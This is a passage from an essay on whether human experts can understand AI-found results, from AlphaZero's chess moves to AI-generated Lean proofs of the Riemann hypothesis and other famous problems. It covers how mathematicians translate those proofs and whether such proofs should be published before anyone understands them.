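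The players also enjoyed AlphaZero's ideas, though we have no evidence that AlphaZero did. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one move "not natural". Like the nine-year-olds who admired forks before using them, they could appreciate a stronger player's idea without having found it themselves, at least after seeing it played out on the board.

Schut and colleagues chose these four players because they were among the people best placed to learn from AlphaZero. An average club player shown the same continuations might see no reason for giving up the queen. The continuations were also short enough to play through in a few minutes, unlike the long proofs that AI systems now give mathematicians.

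## Mathematicians reading proofs found by AI

In 2026 AI systems found proofs that run to dozens or hundreds of pages, and in one case to millions of lines of computer code. Mathematicians who try to read them are in much the same position as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, except that nobody picked out short examples for the mathematicians. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, so the proofs differ in many ways at once. Still, these cases are the most direct evidence we have on whether human experts can follow an AI system's solution to a problem they couldn't solve.

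### Checking a proof without understanding it

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a complete mathematical proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about, but nobody has to read the proof.

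Before such software existed, people had to follow a proof's reasoning to check it, so they usually had some idea of why the result was true. Now they can know that a result is true without having any idea why. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote in November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", Hindustan Times reported.

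Mathematicians want to understand proofs because they can use that understanding elsewhere. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that proofs also turn observed patterns into general principles and show which conditions a conclusion depends on. So one sign that people understand a proof is that they can say what would go wrong if part of it were changed.

### Seventeen million lines

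The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get, however far one counts. Almost nobody doubted it, so mathematicians mainly hoped a proof would give them new ideas.

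On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

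The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Several outlets repeated the figure, but Alpöge said three days later that it was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Others also checked it successfully with separate kernels. So within about a day, mathematicians had very good reason to believe the hypothesis was true, but they still didn't know why it was true.

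The code was hard to read even for people who know Lean. It filled 175,188 files, only one of which contained comments, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Alpöge wrote that it was "full of garbage". Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest was for building the tools that the argument needed, many of them well-known theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A human author would have cited a textbook for most of those.

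On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, again with Claude's help. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and then structured it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code and the version meant for readers has about 300,000, so a shorter proof is evidently not always easier to follow. When the two versions came out, no mathematician had read either from beginning to end.

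### Digging out the argument

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also checked the compact version by computer, has been turning the code into ordinary mathematics with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November his account ran to 265 pages but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. He explains the basic argument in 15 steps, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by something very large but can't be very large themselves.

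A simple example shows why that is useful. If a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between 0 and 999, it must be 0. The real argument is much more complicated and involves elliptic curves and other objects that take years to learn about, but the example gives an outsider some idea of the kind of reasoning in it.

Siniša Slijepčević, who leads a team at the University of Zagreb that also translated the proof, says that at least ten such outlines of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours. In *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, an interview with the Croatian site srednja.hr, he estimates that they covered a superficial 15% to 20% of the proof. They left out the precise construction of an object called the theta tower, which he compares to a very deep hole that somebody had to dig layer by layer. He thinks the most valuable ideas are in that part of the proof.

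A few dozen AI agents spent four days working through the proof, and mathematicians sent them several hundred prompts to stop them getting lost. The AI systems therefore found the proof hard to read too, so at least some of the difficulty must have come from the proof itself and not from a weakness specific to human minds.

The Zagreb team also recognised, in some of the key steps, results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code hadn't credited. A reader who knows where a step comes from can look up what it is for instead of having to work it out from the code alone.

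In early December, two weeks after the release, Slijepčević said that mathematicians understood the key elements well. He thought a professional could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. His team built the tools for the translation, so he may be biased toward optimism. But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, which is much gloomier about AI in mathematics, also reports that leading mathematicians are starting to understand the proof.

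Nobody thinks the proof is beautiful. Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that it isn't a "proof from the Book", their term for one so short and elegant that it shows exactly why something is true. He believes the hypothesis has such a proof. Several elegant partial proofs are each missing a step, and he hopes that an idea buried in the new proof will fill the gap in one of them.

### A fluid proof that taught people little

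OpenAI had solved another famous problem in September 2026. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, and they produced a 166-page paper showing that the equations can. The Lean version of the proof passed its check, and mathematicians accepted the result as correct.

They had much more trouble learning anything from it, as NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported later that month. James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He expected the paper to help the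 field after "some serious re-writing".

### The proof that experts explained

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture comes from the theory of quantum computing, but its central statement is about polynomials. Suppose a polynomial p turns a string of zeros and ones, x, into a number between 0 and 1. The influence of one bit measures how much the result depends on it:

influence of bit i = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

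The conjecture is that if the polynomial has a low degree and its values vary noticeably, then at least one bit noticeably influences its value. It follows that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, used an unreleased Anthropic model to find the proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). He says in the paper that a model also wrote the first draft, which he then edited. The nearly 60-page paper outlines the argument before giving the details, works through examples, and names the earlier research that inspired its steps.

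Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then worked to understand the proof and wrote their own account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise it around four main steps and connect each to what specialists already knew. A good example is their treatment of *certificates*, which are sets of bits that settle a yes-or-no answer whatever the other bits are. The crucial new inequality shows, roughly, that if typical certificates need few bits, some bit must be influential.

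Blanc and colleagues explain that a version of this inequality using the median cost would still be enough to prove the conjecture. A version using the highest cost would not, because the method always leaves some inputs close to the boundary between yes and no, and their certificates can have an extremely high cost. Lean can confirm that the original inequality works, but this doesn't show which weaker versions would also work.

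They also gave up some precision to make the ideas clearer. If V is the variance of the polynomial's values, Turturean guarantees a bit with influence of at least V^2.5/d^6, leaving out a constant factor. The simpler account guarantees only V^8/d^12. With V = 0.1 and d = 10, the guarantee drops from about three in a billion to one in a hundred billion billion. The loss doesn't matter for the conjecture, which only requires some fixed power of V/d.

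This looks like real understanding, though Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models along the way, and nobody can say how much they would have understood without them. It also seems limited to a few specialists. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, wrote that he doesn't fully understand the proof and accepts it because of the Lean check and the experts' explanation, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

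### Why one was easier to read than the others

Length explains little of this. OpenAI's paper was less than three times as long as Turturean's, and Understanding AI reports that number theorists are working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Most of the 17 million lines were clutter, and Sernau and Claude removed more than 99% of them in five days.

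But removing the clutter didn't make the theta tower easy. The Riemann proof seems to be hard partly because its ideas are hard and partly because it combines areas of mathematics that few people know equally well. The central idea of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is also new, but specialists already knew what certificates and influences were.

I think most of the trouble with Navier–Stokes came from the writing. Unfamiliar ideas are a less likely explanation, because experts were already close to a solution when OpenAI announced its own, and they complained mostly about how it was written.

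Two other differences make the comparison less reliable. Blanc and colleagues had published research that year on what would follow from the conjecture, so they were unusually well prepared. They also saw the proof before the public did, while NPR interviewed mathematicians within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and some of those mathematicians may understand that proof much better by now.

### Hard to read, or impossible to understand

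None of these cases shows a barrier that work couldn't remove. If human minds were closed, in McGinn's sense, to some concept in the Riemann proof, we would expect readers to get stuck at the same place whatever help they had. Instead, as Deutsch would predict, they have kept making progress, and have traced some of the key steps to results people published years ago.

But the cases are a weak test of his view. AI systems learn mathematics from what humans have written, and Lean's library is made of definitions that humans understand, so we would expect their proofs to use mostly human concepts. A system that developed its own mathematics for a century might be much harder to follow. We also can't tell from two weeks of progress whether the deeper, more intuitive understanding that Slijepčević wants will ever come.

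Time is a more immediate problem. A mathematician who needs several years to check one proof will get through perhaps a dozen in a career. *Mathematik und KI*, on the Austrian site news.at, reports that OpenAI released 721 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. Even if mathematicians could understand any single AI proof, they may understand a shrinking share of all the proofs AI produces.

Mathematicians' task is less hopeless when AI helps explain the proofs. AI systems did much of the work of simplifying the Riemann proof, and did in days what might have taken a team of mathematicians years. They can also answer a reader's questions.

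A fluent explanation may leave readers feeling that they understand a proof when they don't. Lean checks the code, not the English explanation. Two of the longest accounts of the Riemann proof, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and by the start of December no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full. Readers could test their understanding by putting the explanation away and trying to prove a slightly different result, or by identifying which steps would fail under a weaker assumption, as Blanc and colleagues did.

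### Whether to publish before anyone understands

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the proof "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects both remarks. But Maynard thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

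Calegari cares about understanding as much as the critics do. He tells students that understanding is the goal, and that mathematics isn't a race to prove something first by pressing a button. In a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, he criticised OpenAI's October manuscripts as badly written and argued that journals should give more weight to ideas and explanation. Yet he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Using an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it.

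So the two sides disagree more about whether a discoverer should explain a proof before releasing it than about what mathematics is for. The public release let people in Waterloo, Zagreb and elsewhere start work at once, which supports Calegari. But Conrad could reply that Anthropic needed only five more days to produce a version hundreds of times shorter, and that Alpöge could have waited for it.
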